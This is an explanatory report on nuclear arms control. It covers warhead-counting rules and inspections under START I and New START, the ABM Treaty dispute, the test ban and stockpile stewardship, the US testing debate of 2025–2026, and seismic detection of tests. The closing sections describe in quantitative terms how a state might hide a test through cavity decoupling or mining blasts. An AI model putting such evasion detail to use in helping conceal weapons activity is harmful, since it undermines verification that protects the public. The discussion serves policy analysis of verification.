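The commentary's example is a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if it has flown with only two. American experts thought modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient.

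A country could also lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile type by removing some, which negotiators called downloading. It might put them back later, so START I limited the credit for downloading to 1,250 warheads on each side. If a country removed more than two warheads per missile, it also had to destroy the platforms that had held them and fit new ones.

Each side could carry out ten reentry vehicle inspections a year to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. In other inspections, inspectors checked the lists of missiles, launchers and bombers that the governments updated every six months.

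The attributed totals could be far too low or far too high. Each of 150 American bombers counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles, so as many as 1,500 weapons could go uncounted. For missiles, the totals became too high as the United States removed warheads after the Cold War. In July 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the last START I data showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. The type-based count had been a cautious estimate in 1991, but by 2009 it was more than two and a half times the Pentagon's figure.

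### How New START counted what was there

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It used a much simpler rule for missiles, counting each reentry vehicle mounted on them as one warhead, according to the copy of the treaty held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Bombers remained an exception. Each counted as one warhead regardless of its load, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

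This rule works only if an inspector can check an individual missile, and it has to be possible without revealing the design of the warheads. An inspection went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors arrived in the country at short notice and then named the base they wanted to visit, where the hosts had to stop moving missiles.
2. The hosts told them how many reentry vehicles each missile at the base carried.
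3. The inspectors chose a missile. Each had its own serial number, or unique identifier, which the hosts also displayed on or near the launcher.
4. The hosts placed covers over the reentry vehicles and showed the inspectors the front of the missile.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said that one of them was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

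A reentry vehicle can hold only one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so the inspectors did not need to look inside. The covers hid the shape and materials but not the number. However, a cover that was too large could hide an extra warhead, and this had caused trouble under START I. A U.S. Department of Defense document gives the dimensions of the cover that Russia used on its SS-25 missiles, 229 centimetres long and 132 centimetres across at the rear, and records Russia's agreement to extra measurements, visual checks and seals.

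Ten such inspections a year could cover only a small part of the force. Suppose Russia had secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in every ten. Inspecting one randomly chosen missile would have a 10 percent chance of exposing the violation, and inspecting ten would have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With a force of 500 missiles, Russia would have taken that risk for 50 extra warheads, about 3 percent of the treaty limit. Inspecting a small sample was therefore a reasonable basis for adequate verification.

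New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that this loss was smaller than it appears, because one new inspection could cover what had previously taken two and Russia had fewer sites to inspect. Critics worried more about other losses. A piece published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, argues that the United States would know less about Russia's forces because American monitors had left the Votkinsk missile plant and each side could choose which telemetry to share.

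New START's telemetry provisions were weaker. Under the annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the parties agreed each year on how much to exchange and could hide the data from other launches. But the treaty did not limit throw-weight or derive its warhead counts from tests, so verification depended much less on telemetry. The critics mainly objected to losing intelligence on future Russian missiles, which is a real loss but a different problem from being unable to verify the treaty's limits.

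Another disadvantage of counting actual warheads was that the count, though accurate for the present force, gave little indication of how quickly that force could grow. If a country had 400 missiles that carried one warhead each but had room for three, New START would count 400 warheads, while a type rule based on tests would count 1,200. The country could reach the higher number by mounting 800 warheads from storage, which New START did not limit.

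### Clauses for weapons that did not yet exist

None of these counting rules covered a weapon that was neither a missile nor a bomber, so negotiators tried to agree in advance on how to handle one. They usually referred the problem to a consultative commission, where delegations from the two governments met in private. The Standing Consultative Commission served the SALT agreements and the ABM Treaty from 1972. START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. All three made decisions by agreement, so neither side could be outvoted.

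The commissions handled technical problems well. START I's commission could change procedures without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the telemetry protocol includes several such changes. Under one from November 1992, the United States and Russia supplied each other with the machines needed to play their telemetry tapes. New weapons were harder to handle because they affected what each side was allowed to have.

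The ABM Treaty of 1972 dealt with new technologies in Agreed Statement D. The treaty allowed a small number of fixed, land-based missile defences and banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It described a defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace these, so Statement D provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" were created, limits on them would have to be discussed in the treaty's consultative commission and agreed by amendment.

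In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included space-based lasers. Two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the technology of 1972, so the ban on space-based systems did not apply to lasers. On this "broad" reading, Statement D was the only provision that dealt with new technology, and it restricted deployment but not development or testing. Sofaer asked why the negotiators would have written Statement D if the rest of the treaty already covered future systems.

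Defenders of the older, "narrow" reading answered that the word "currently" showed the list of components was a set of examples, so the ban on space-based systems included lasers. In their view, Statement D still had a purpose, because without it one side might have deployed lasers in the fixed land-based defences that the treaty permitted. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, supported this reading. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn studied the classified negotiating record and concluded that it also supported the narrow reading, and that Nixon's officials had explained the treaty to the Senate in the same way.

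The narrow reading fits the text better, since the broad one makes the word "currently" almost redundant. It also prevailed in practice. The administration insisted the broad reading was legally correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The negotiators had correctly anticipated the technology when they wrote the clause, and even Sofaer accepted that nobody could deploy the new systems without agreement. The United States ended that restriction in 2002 by withdrawing from the treaty.

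START I's clause on "new kinds" of strategic arms was weaker than the ABM Treaty's provision, under which a new system stayed undeployed if talks failed. Either government could raise a new weapon in the START I commission, but according to the American commentary, neither side could veto the other's weapon, and a country could deploy its own while the talks continued. The United States also maintained that the clause could not cover future non-nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union did not accept this.

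Under New START, a party that believed a new kind of strategic arm was emerging still had the right to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, three of which raised questions about what the treaty covered.

Avangard is a glide vehicle that a missile carries to high speed and then releases to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a commentary on START I, had already noted that boost-glide vehicles "might be considered new kinds". The clause on new kinds was not needed for Avangard, however. Russia mounted Avangard on the RS-18, the same missile that had counted as MIRVed in 1979. New START already listed the RS-18, so the missile and its glide vehicle fell under the ordinary limits. Russia showed the system to American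 inspectors in November 2019, a month before putting it into service.

New START did not limit the other two, which are neither ballistic missiles nor heavy bombers. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile whose range Russia describes as practically unlimited. American officials argued that such weapons could be new kinds of strategic arms, while Russian officials replied that they were unrelated to the treaty's categories. The clause gave the United States the right to discuss the weapons, but it could not limit them without Russia's consent. Russia announced tests of both in October 2025.

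The treaty's existing definitions thus did more to control Russia's new weapons than the clause written for new weapons. Avangard could fly in a way that no earlier warhead had, but it still had to be launched on a missile that the treaty counted.

### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. According to the encyclopedia article *New START*, Russia said it would continue to observe the numerical limits. It stopped supplying the data the treaty required, and the United States withheld its own in response. For the last three years, the limits rested on voluntary promises, and neither side could check the other's warhead count by inspection.

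Putin proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but they reached no formal agreement before it expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

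President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China has traditionally said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it joins them. Xi Jinping did not repeat this condition when the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but included no steps to limit arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

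## Test bans and the laboratory methods that replaced test explosions

The missile treaties limited how many launchers or warheads a country could have. A test ban instead prohibits an activity, on the theory that no military will rely on a new kind of nuclear weapon that has never been exploded. The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in September 1992. Its laboratories have nevertheless assessed its warheads as safe and reliable every year since 1996, and they are now working on new ones. Whether computer simulation has overtaken the ban depends on what the explosions were for.

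### What designers learned from explosions

Most modern nuclear weapons have two stages, a primary and a secondary. In the primary, ordinary high explosive compresses a hollow plutonium shell, called the pit, until a runaway chain reaction begins. A small amount of fusion fuel, called the boost gas, strengthens the explosion. Radiation from the primary then sets off the secondary, which fails if the primary is too weak.

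The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that a typical American weapon has about 6,000 components. A test ban affects only the primary, the secondary and a few associated parts. Engineers can still test everything else, for example by launching a missile with a dummy warhead.

Garwin (1997), in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, reports that the United States typically needed about six explosions to develop a new model, and France about 22. Designers used these explosions to find out whether a new idea worked, whether the factory's version performed like the prototype, and whether the weapon was safe. If a bullet sets off the high explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above about 2 kilograms of TNT must be less than one in a million. A design that has passed this safety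 check does not need to go through it again.

Test explosions were much less useful for checking whether old warheads still worked. In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always a new one from the production line. If one warhead in ten of some type has a fault, a single explosion has a 10 percent chance of testing a faulty one. According to Garwin, the laboratories also took apart 11 warheads of each type every year. By the same calculation as for New START's inspections, that gives about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one faulty warhead, as long as inspectors can see the fault. Ending test explosions therefore made it only slightly harder to maintain existing warheads, but much harder to develop new designs.

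### From the atmosphere to the laboratory

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was largely a response to protests about radioactive fallout, and most of the protests ended once testing moved underground. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers could still develop new weapons under this limit, and the designs in today's American stockpile date mainly from the 1970s and early 1980s.

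President Carter came close to agreeing to a complete test ban in the late 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, he drew back after hearing arguments that the United States needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and develop new ones.

By 1992 the second argument was much weaker. The Cold War was over, the military did not need any designs that would require testing, and the National Academy's panel judged that existing designs were already approaching physical limits. Congress suspended American tests that year. As with the launcher freeze of 1972, the United States gave up something it no longer planned to do much of.

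President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993. He acknowledged that more tests would have some technical benefits, but thought they would lead other countries to resume testing and would undermine efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Under the zero-yield standard, it forbids any explosive experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

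The treaty is still not in force. By December 2025, 178 states had ratified it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). But it cannot take effect until all of 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

France prepared for the ban by using its final series of test explosions, which began in 1995, to validate what its government called a "robust warhead" concept. It signed the treaty the next year. The government later explained that new warheads would follow this concept because it could not prove their performance by testing. The United States had gained a similar advantage with MIRVs by finishing most of its flight tests before offering to ban them.

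### The parts of stockpile stewardship

Clinton also promised in 1993 to find other ways of maintaining confidence in American warheads. The result was stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines several kinds of evidence, none of which reproduces a nuclear explosion.

| Method | What it shows | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Archived data from over 1,000 tests | How earlier designs behaved when they exploded | Evidence about designs unlike the tested ones |
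| Supercomputer models | The probable effect of a flaw or a change | The measurements that the models depend on |
| Radiography of mock implosions | How a pit of substitute material moves as it collapses | The chain reaction and everything after it |
| Laser fusion | How tiny samples behave at extreme heat and pressure | The behaviour of a full-size weapon |
| Subcritical experiments | How real plutonium responds to high explosive | A growing chain reaction |
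| Surveillance of stored warheads | Corrosion, warping and other signs of age | Proof that a flawed warhead would still work |

The laboratories need enormous computers mainly to model flaws in weapons. Garwin explains that if a weapon is a perfect sphere, a model can follow perhaps 1,000 points along one radius. For a weapon shaped like an American football, the model needs about a million points. A warped part or an open joint breaks the symmetry and raises the number to about a billion. Designers in the 1970s could not run such calculations, and had little need to while they could explode a prototype.

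In radiography, scientists build a mock primary with harmless metal in place of plutonium, set off the high explosive and take X-ray pictures of the collapsing metal. A facility at Los Alamos takes the pictures from two directions. They show whether the implosion keeps its proper shape.

At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers deliver more than a megajoule of energy to heat and compress a pellet of fusion fuel. Garwin thought only part of this expensive project was directly useful for stewardship. He argued that much of that part had more to do with keeping expertise and being ready if the test ban collapsed than with maintaining existing warheads.

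Subcritical experiments come closest to the legal limit. Scientists use high explosive on real plutonium, but in an amount or arrangement that keeps the average number of further fissions caused by each fission below one. If the average is 0.9, then 1,000 initial fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and so on until the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in total. If the average is 1.1, the number of fissions per generation grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 generations. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

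Garwin's view is that surveillance should have come first. Some ageing is predictable. Half of the tritium in the boost gas decays every 12.3 years, so technicians replace it on a schedule. Plutonium lasts much longer. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites studies that put the minimum lifetime of a pit at 85 to 100 years.

Making replacement parts can be harder than finding the worn ones. American factories stopped producing Fogbank, a material in the W76 warhead, in the mid-1990s. Requalifying the process later took the laboratories substantial effort, and they finished in 2008. An explosive test would not have restored the lost manufacturing knowledge.

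The laboratories bring all this evidence together by comparing a warhead's margin with the uncertainty about it:

*confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty*

Suppose a secondary needs at least 7 units of energy from the primary, and the best estimate is that it will get 10, a margin of 3. If the uncertainty is 1 unit, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3 and the warhead should work, but if the uncertainty is 3 units, the ratio is only 1 and the warhead is less certain to work. Better experiments and models reduce the uncertainty. A design that differs greatly from anything in the archive increases it, because there are no longer test results to check the models against.

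### What the National Academies concluded

The 2002 panel judged that the United States could maintain its existing warheads without explosions, provided it paid for the work and managed it properly. The panel's conditions included a skilled workforce, more surveillance, greater performance margins in primaries, and "change discipline", or resisting unnecessary alterations to the nuclear parts.

Some weapons experts had long argued that only explosions would reveal certain faults. A 1983 report by J. W. Rosengren collected examples of problems in deployed warheads. Ray Kidder of the Livermore laboratory reviewed them and found that almost all either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from inadequate testing during development. The panel added that all these failures had appeared within three years of deployment, an age today's warheads passed decades ago.

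In 2012 a second committee found that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile had turned out better than the 2002 panel expected. It also relaxed the earlier advice against changing the nuclear parts. Besides refurbishing a warhead with nearly identical components, the committee considered it feasible to reuse components from other tested warheads or make new ones that differed somewhat from tested designs. It warned that some of these changes would need case-by-case analysis and better science than was then available.

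The same committee compared what different states could achieve with explosions of different sizes. The table gives part of its assessment.

| Size of test explosion | State with little test experience | State with long test experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simple, bulky fission weapons | Also some insight into boosted weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion weapons | Also proof of compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
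| Over 10 kilotons | Thermonuclear weapons, eventually | New kinds of thermonuclear weapon |

A test ban therefore cannot prevent a state from building its first crude weapon, which depends more on obtaining uranium or plutonium than on testing. The ban is a much greater obstacle to a modern two-stage weapon. The National Research Council committee concluded that newcomers could not be confident in such a weapon without tests of several kilotons. Russia and China would also need such tests for strategic weapons outside their past experience.

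### Whether a new design needs a test

In 2012 the committee thought nuclear-weapon states could probably modify their weapons without test explosions if they stayed within the range of designs they had already tested. No later public study seems to have examined this limit in comparable detail. Spaulding (2023), in *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, writes that stewardship has now given the laboratories enough confidence to rely on it for new designs as well as maintenance. He describes the warheads planned for new American missiles and aircraft as the first new designs to enter the stockpile since the 1980s.

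The programme has since grown. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads is running seven modernization programmes at once. A new subprogramme covers the design, prototyping and accelerated testing of further weapons. The agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in 2027, up from $9.2 billion for 2017. These sums also cover factories and are not adjusted for inflation.

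Private companies are also moving into laboratory weapons testing. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque. By the end of the decade, its developers plan to expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such experiments can also help check whether new weapon designs will have the intended effect.

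New weapons vary, however, in how far they depart from tested designs. Laboratories can probably certify, without a test, a warhead with freshly made pits and a slightly altered version of a tested primary, because the models already cover similar designs. The X-ray laser that American scientists explored in the 1980s, which would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion, had no such tested predecessor. For designs like that, the 2012 judgment still looks sound, because nobody has shown that a model can replace test data that do not exist. Some analysts worry that ambitious designs will create pressure to resume testing.

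### Did simulation overtake the treaty?

Garwin answers that the treaty bans only nuclear explosions. States that sign it do not agree to give up their weapons, reduce them or even stop developing them, so a laboratory that improves a warhead by simulation is not using a loophole that the negotiators overlooked.

The American record supports him. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration thought a formal definition "unnecessary" and likely to cause problems, and instead gave the Senate a list of activities that would remain legal. These included computer modelling, laser fusion and subcritical experiments, which are the main parts of stockpile stewardship.

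Stewardship was also one of the domestic conditions for American support of the ban. In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a zero-yield treaty and, as part of the same arrangement, ordered annual certification of the stockpile. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, he attached six safeguards, one of which was to maintain modern weapons laboratories. Garwin observed that much of the stewardship programme served to preserve the ability to design and test new weapons if the treaty ever ended. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Doubts about whether stewardship would work were an important reason.

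The claim that technology has weakened the ban still has some merit. The treaty allows a state to deploy an untested weapon, but lack of confidence in the design discourages it from doing so. As simulation improves, states can be confident in a wider range of designs, so the treaty restrains them less even if everyone complies. The change in expert advice between 2002 and 2012 shows this happening. The weakening has been gradual, and the most radical designs still seem to require test explosions.

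Another limitation of the ban is that it leaves states free to build more of the warheads they already have, even though it makes better ones harder to invent. SALT I had roughly the opposite limitation, because it restricted the number of launchers but not what each could do. The 2002 panel noted that the main obstacle to the United States building more warheads of tested designs would be a shortage of factory capacity for pits. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since its last declared test in 1996.

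### The advantage of a large archive

A ban on new tests leaves each country with the data it already has, and some countries have far more than others. The Natural Resources Defense Council counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 British and 45 Chinese. The American government's total is 1,054, which includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Spaulding counts only 11 tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea combined.

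The real difference is somewhat smaller than the difference in test counts, since many explosions repeated earlier work or had little to do with a particular warhead. But China's 45 tests would be enough for about seven designs at the American rate of six tests each, and only two at the French rate of 22. A state with a small archive has fewer proven designs to modify and fewer results to check its models against. It therefore has reason to complain that the ban gives states that tested more a lasting lead in simulation.

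The American lead in test data and computing is also the best technical argument against new American tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that Russia and China were at a disadvantage because the United States had tested more and had much better computational tools. If Washington resumed testing, they could follow and catch up. This inequality gives an American government that wants to stay ahead a reason not to test, though someone who wants a fair treaty may object to it.

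### The American debate since October 2025

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that Putin had just announced tests of the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon drone. Those were tests of delivery systems, so it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions.

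Energy Secretary Chris Wright said four days later that he did not. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025) reports that Wright described the planned tests as "system tests" and "non-critical explosions". CNN reported that the president's order had confused officials at the agency responsible for carrying it out. The government had completed its annual certification of the stockpile only weeks earlier, on 22 September, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*.

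The State Department took a different position in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, its senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield, in breach of their moratoria. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States would return to testing (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). American officials thus presented the plan mainly as reciprocity. Schneider (2025) had already argued in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* that Russia, and possibly China, was testing while the United States refrained.

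Even if the allegations are true, the United States might not learn much by copying such tests. In 2012 the National Research Council committee found that very-low-yield explosions might be of some use to Russia, which had relied on them more heavily in its weapons programme, but would add little to American stewardship. The laboratories' leaders told the committee that they would rather spend the money on modelling and other experiments. Larger tests would teach designers more, but Russia and China could then conduct larger tests too.

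Another supporter of testing, a former Trump official, wrote in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese arsenals. In 2020 some advocates thought a test might help in negotiations with both countries. A test might show resolve, but it might also start a new round of testing. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind.

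The United States also could not conduct a full underground test quickly. It aims to be ready within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. If Trump's post had been such an order, that would mean between October 2027 and October 2028. The plan for meeting the 36-month deadline is to test an existing warhead with only limited instruments. Such a hurried test would send a political signal but yield relatively little scientific data.

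American officials have continued to give different answers about explosive testing. In March 2026 the nominee to command US nuclear forces told senators that he saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). The same week, DiNanno declined to rule out full-scale underground explosions. In May, Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was no technical need for explosive tests but that "there may be other reasons" for a president to order one, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Brandon Williams, who runs the warhead agency, said it already conducted more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

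In August 2026 Yeaw was still talking about preparing to resume test explosions while also pursuing arms control, and he cited suspected Chinese tests as the justification, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association, had proposed technical talks among the five main nuclear powers to settle suspicions about very small explosions at old test sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to such visits.

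## How monitors learned to detect nuclear tests, and where detection stops

Monitors caught up with underground nuclear testing, whereas multiple warheads took weapons technology beyond what monitors could see. In 1963 they often could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but forty years later they could identify all but fairly small explosions.

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes a year would be as large as an explosion of a given size, but not how many of those sites a government needed to visit to feel safe, or how much spying it should tolerate in return. The two sides also disagreed about inspection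 procedures, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This mainly produces compressional waves, which move rock back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This produces strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side, and more of the long, slow waves that travel along the surface.

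The classic test for telling an explosion from an earthquake compares two magnitudes for the same event. Body-wave magnitude comes from compressional waves with a period of about half a second to one second, and surface-wave magnitude from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* explains that an explosion has a much smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

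Small events are harder to identify because their surface waves disappear into the background noise, so analysts compare the compressional and shear waves at nearby stations instead. Even a clear result shows only that something exploded. Mining companies routinely set off large chemical explosions, and proof that an explosion was nuclear usually requires leaked radioactive material or a visit to the site.

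### From magnitude to yield

Once seismologists have identified an explosion, they can estimate its yield from its body-wave magnitude. A common formula for hard rock like that under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is:

*magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)*

For a magnitude of 5.2, subtracting 4.45 leaves 0.75, and dividing by 0.75 gives 1, so the yield is 10¹, or 10 kilotons. The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 corresponds to a magnitude of about 6.1. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives the same magnitude for the largest Soviet tests under that treaty.

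Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. An error of 0.2 changes the yield estimate by a factor of almost two. Geology can cause larger errors. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves, so a test there registers about 0.4 lower than an equally powerful test in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would conclude it exceeded 500 kilotons.

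American officials knew about the difference but argued for years over how much to correct for it. The argument mattered because the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by arms control analysts, says the treaty was then in "Senate limbo".

In 1988 the two governments tackled the problem by measuring each other's explosions. For the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists came to a test in Nevada in August, and Americans went to one in Kazakhstan in September. The visitors placed a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave and hence the yield, without relying on waves that had crossed thousands of kilometres of unfamiliar rock. Seismologists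 could also check their formulas against the result.

In 1990 the two sides agreed on a protocol that allowed such measurements at large tests, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. In this case politics and measurement were hard to separate, because the dispute over yields was real, but scientists could visit each other's test sites only once their leaders wanted an agreement.

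### Muffled explosions

An evader can try to weaken the seismic signal at its source by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently, so the rock springs back instead of breaking and much less energy travels outward. With a decoupling factor of 70, a 700-ton explosion produces the same size signal as a tightly packed 10-ton one.

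The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reprints the summary of the National Academy's 2002 study, which found that only one test had ever achieved a factor of 70. That test took place in salt and had a yield of only about 0.4 kilotons. For harder rock, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a factor of 20 to 40 from the Academies' 2012 study. The shape of the cavity also matters. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved factors of only about 5 to 10.

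Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton test would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. A sphere that size has a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres, or roughly 13 Olympic swimming pools, and a 10-kiloton test would need about ten times that volume. The evader has to dig the cavity at depth and dispose of the rock without being detected by satellite. Radioactive gas may still escape through cracks. The explosion may also be more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, which would make the cavity too small to hide the test.

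Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how both sides of the test-ban debate used decoupling in their arguments. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the evader and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences for a state that was caught. Experiments could narrow the range of plausible decoupling factors, but senators would still have to decide whether one undetected half-kiloton test was acceptable.

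One test is also rarely enough for an evader. The National Research Council committee of 2012 concluded that a state in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of detection would have to keep its yield below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling. If the state needed six tests, the typical American number for a new model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of detection, monitors would have about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of detecting at least one.

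The only other method of evasion the 2002 panel took seriously was hiding a test behind a large mining blast. Mines usually fire their charges one after another, which makes a weak seismic signal for the amount of explosive. The nuclear yield could therefore be no more than about 10 percent of the total, so hiding a 100-ton test would take a blast of 1,000 tons. By 2012 better monitoring had made this method less credible.

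### Building the monitoring network

Work on a worldwide network began long before the treaty it would serve. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They spent the next two decades designing and testing the network.

National stations held their first worldwide trial in 1984, mainly exchanging measurements that analysts had taken from recordings, such as arrival times and amplitudes. A second trial, in 1991, added the recordings. In the third, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype international centre. When governments agreed on a comprehensive ban in 1996, they could build on a working model. Daley sees this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, although he notes that the process took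 twenty years.

The result was the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna. In February 2026, 307 of the system's 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). Besides seismometers, it has underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases such as xenon. Many seismic stations are arrays of instruments spread over several kilometres. When analysts align and add the instruments' recordings, the signal grows faster than the noise. In theory, an array of 16 instruments can detect signals four times weaker than a single instrument can.

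The organization collects and analyses the data, but the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The table gives some published estimates of what the network can detect when a tester makes no attempt at evasion. The 2002 estimates come from the Academy panel and assume a complete network. The 2012 estimates come from the National Research Council, and the last from the CTBTO.

| Where the explosion takes place | Smallest yield detected or identified | Year of estimate |
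|---|---|---|
| Underground in hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America | 100 tons | 2002 |
| Underground at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site | 10 tons or less | 2002 |
| In the atmosphere over northern continents | 500 tons | 2002 |
| Underground anywhere | well below 1,000 tons | 2012 |
| In the ocean | 10 tons, and under 1 ton in most areas | 2012 |
| Current general capability | about 500 tonnes | 2026 |

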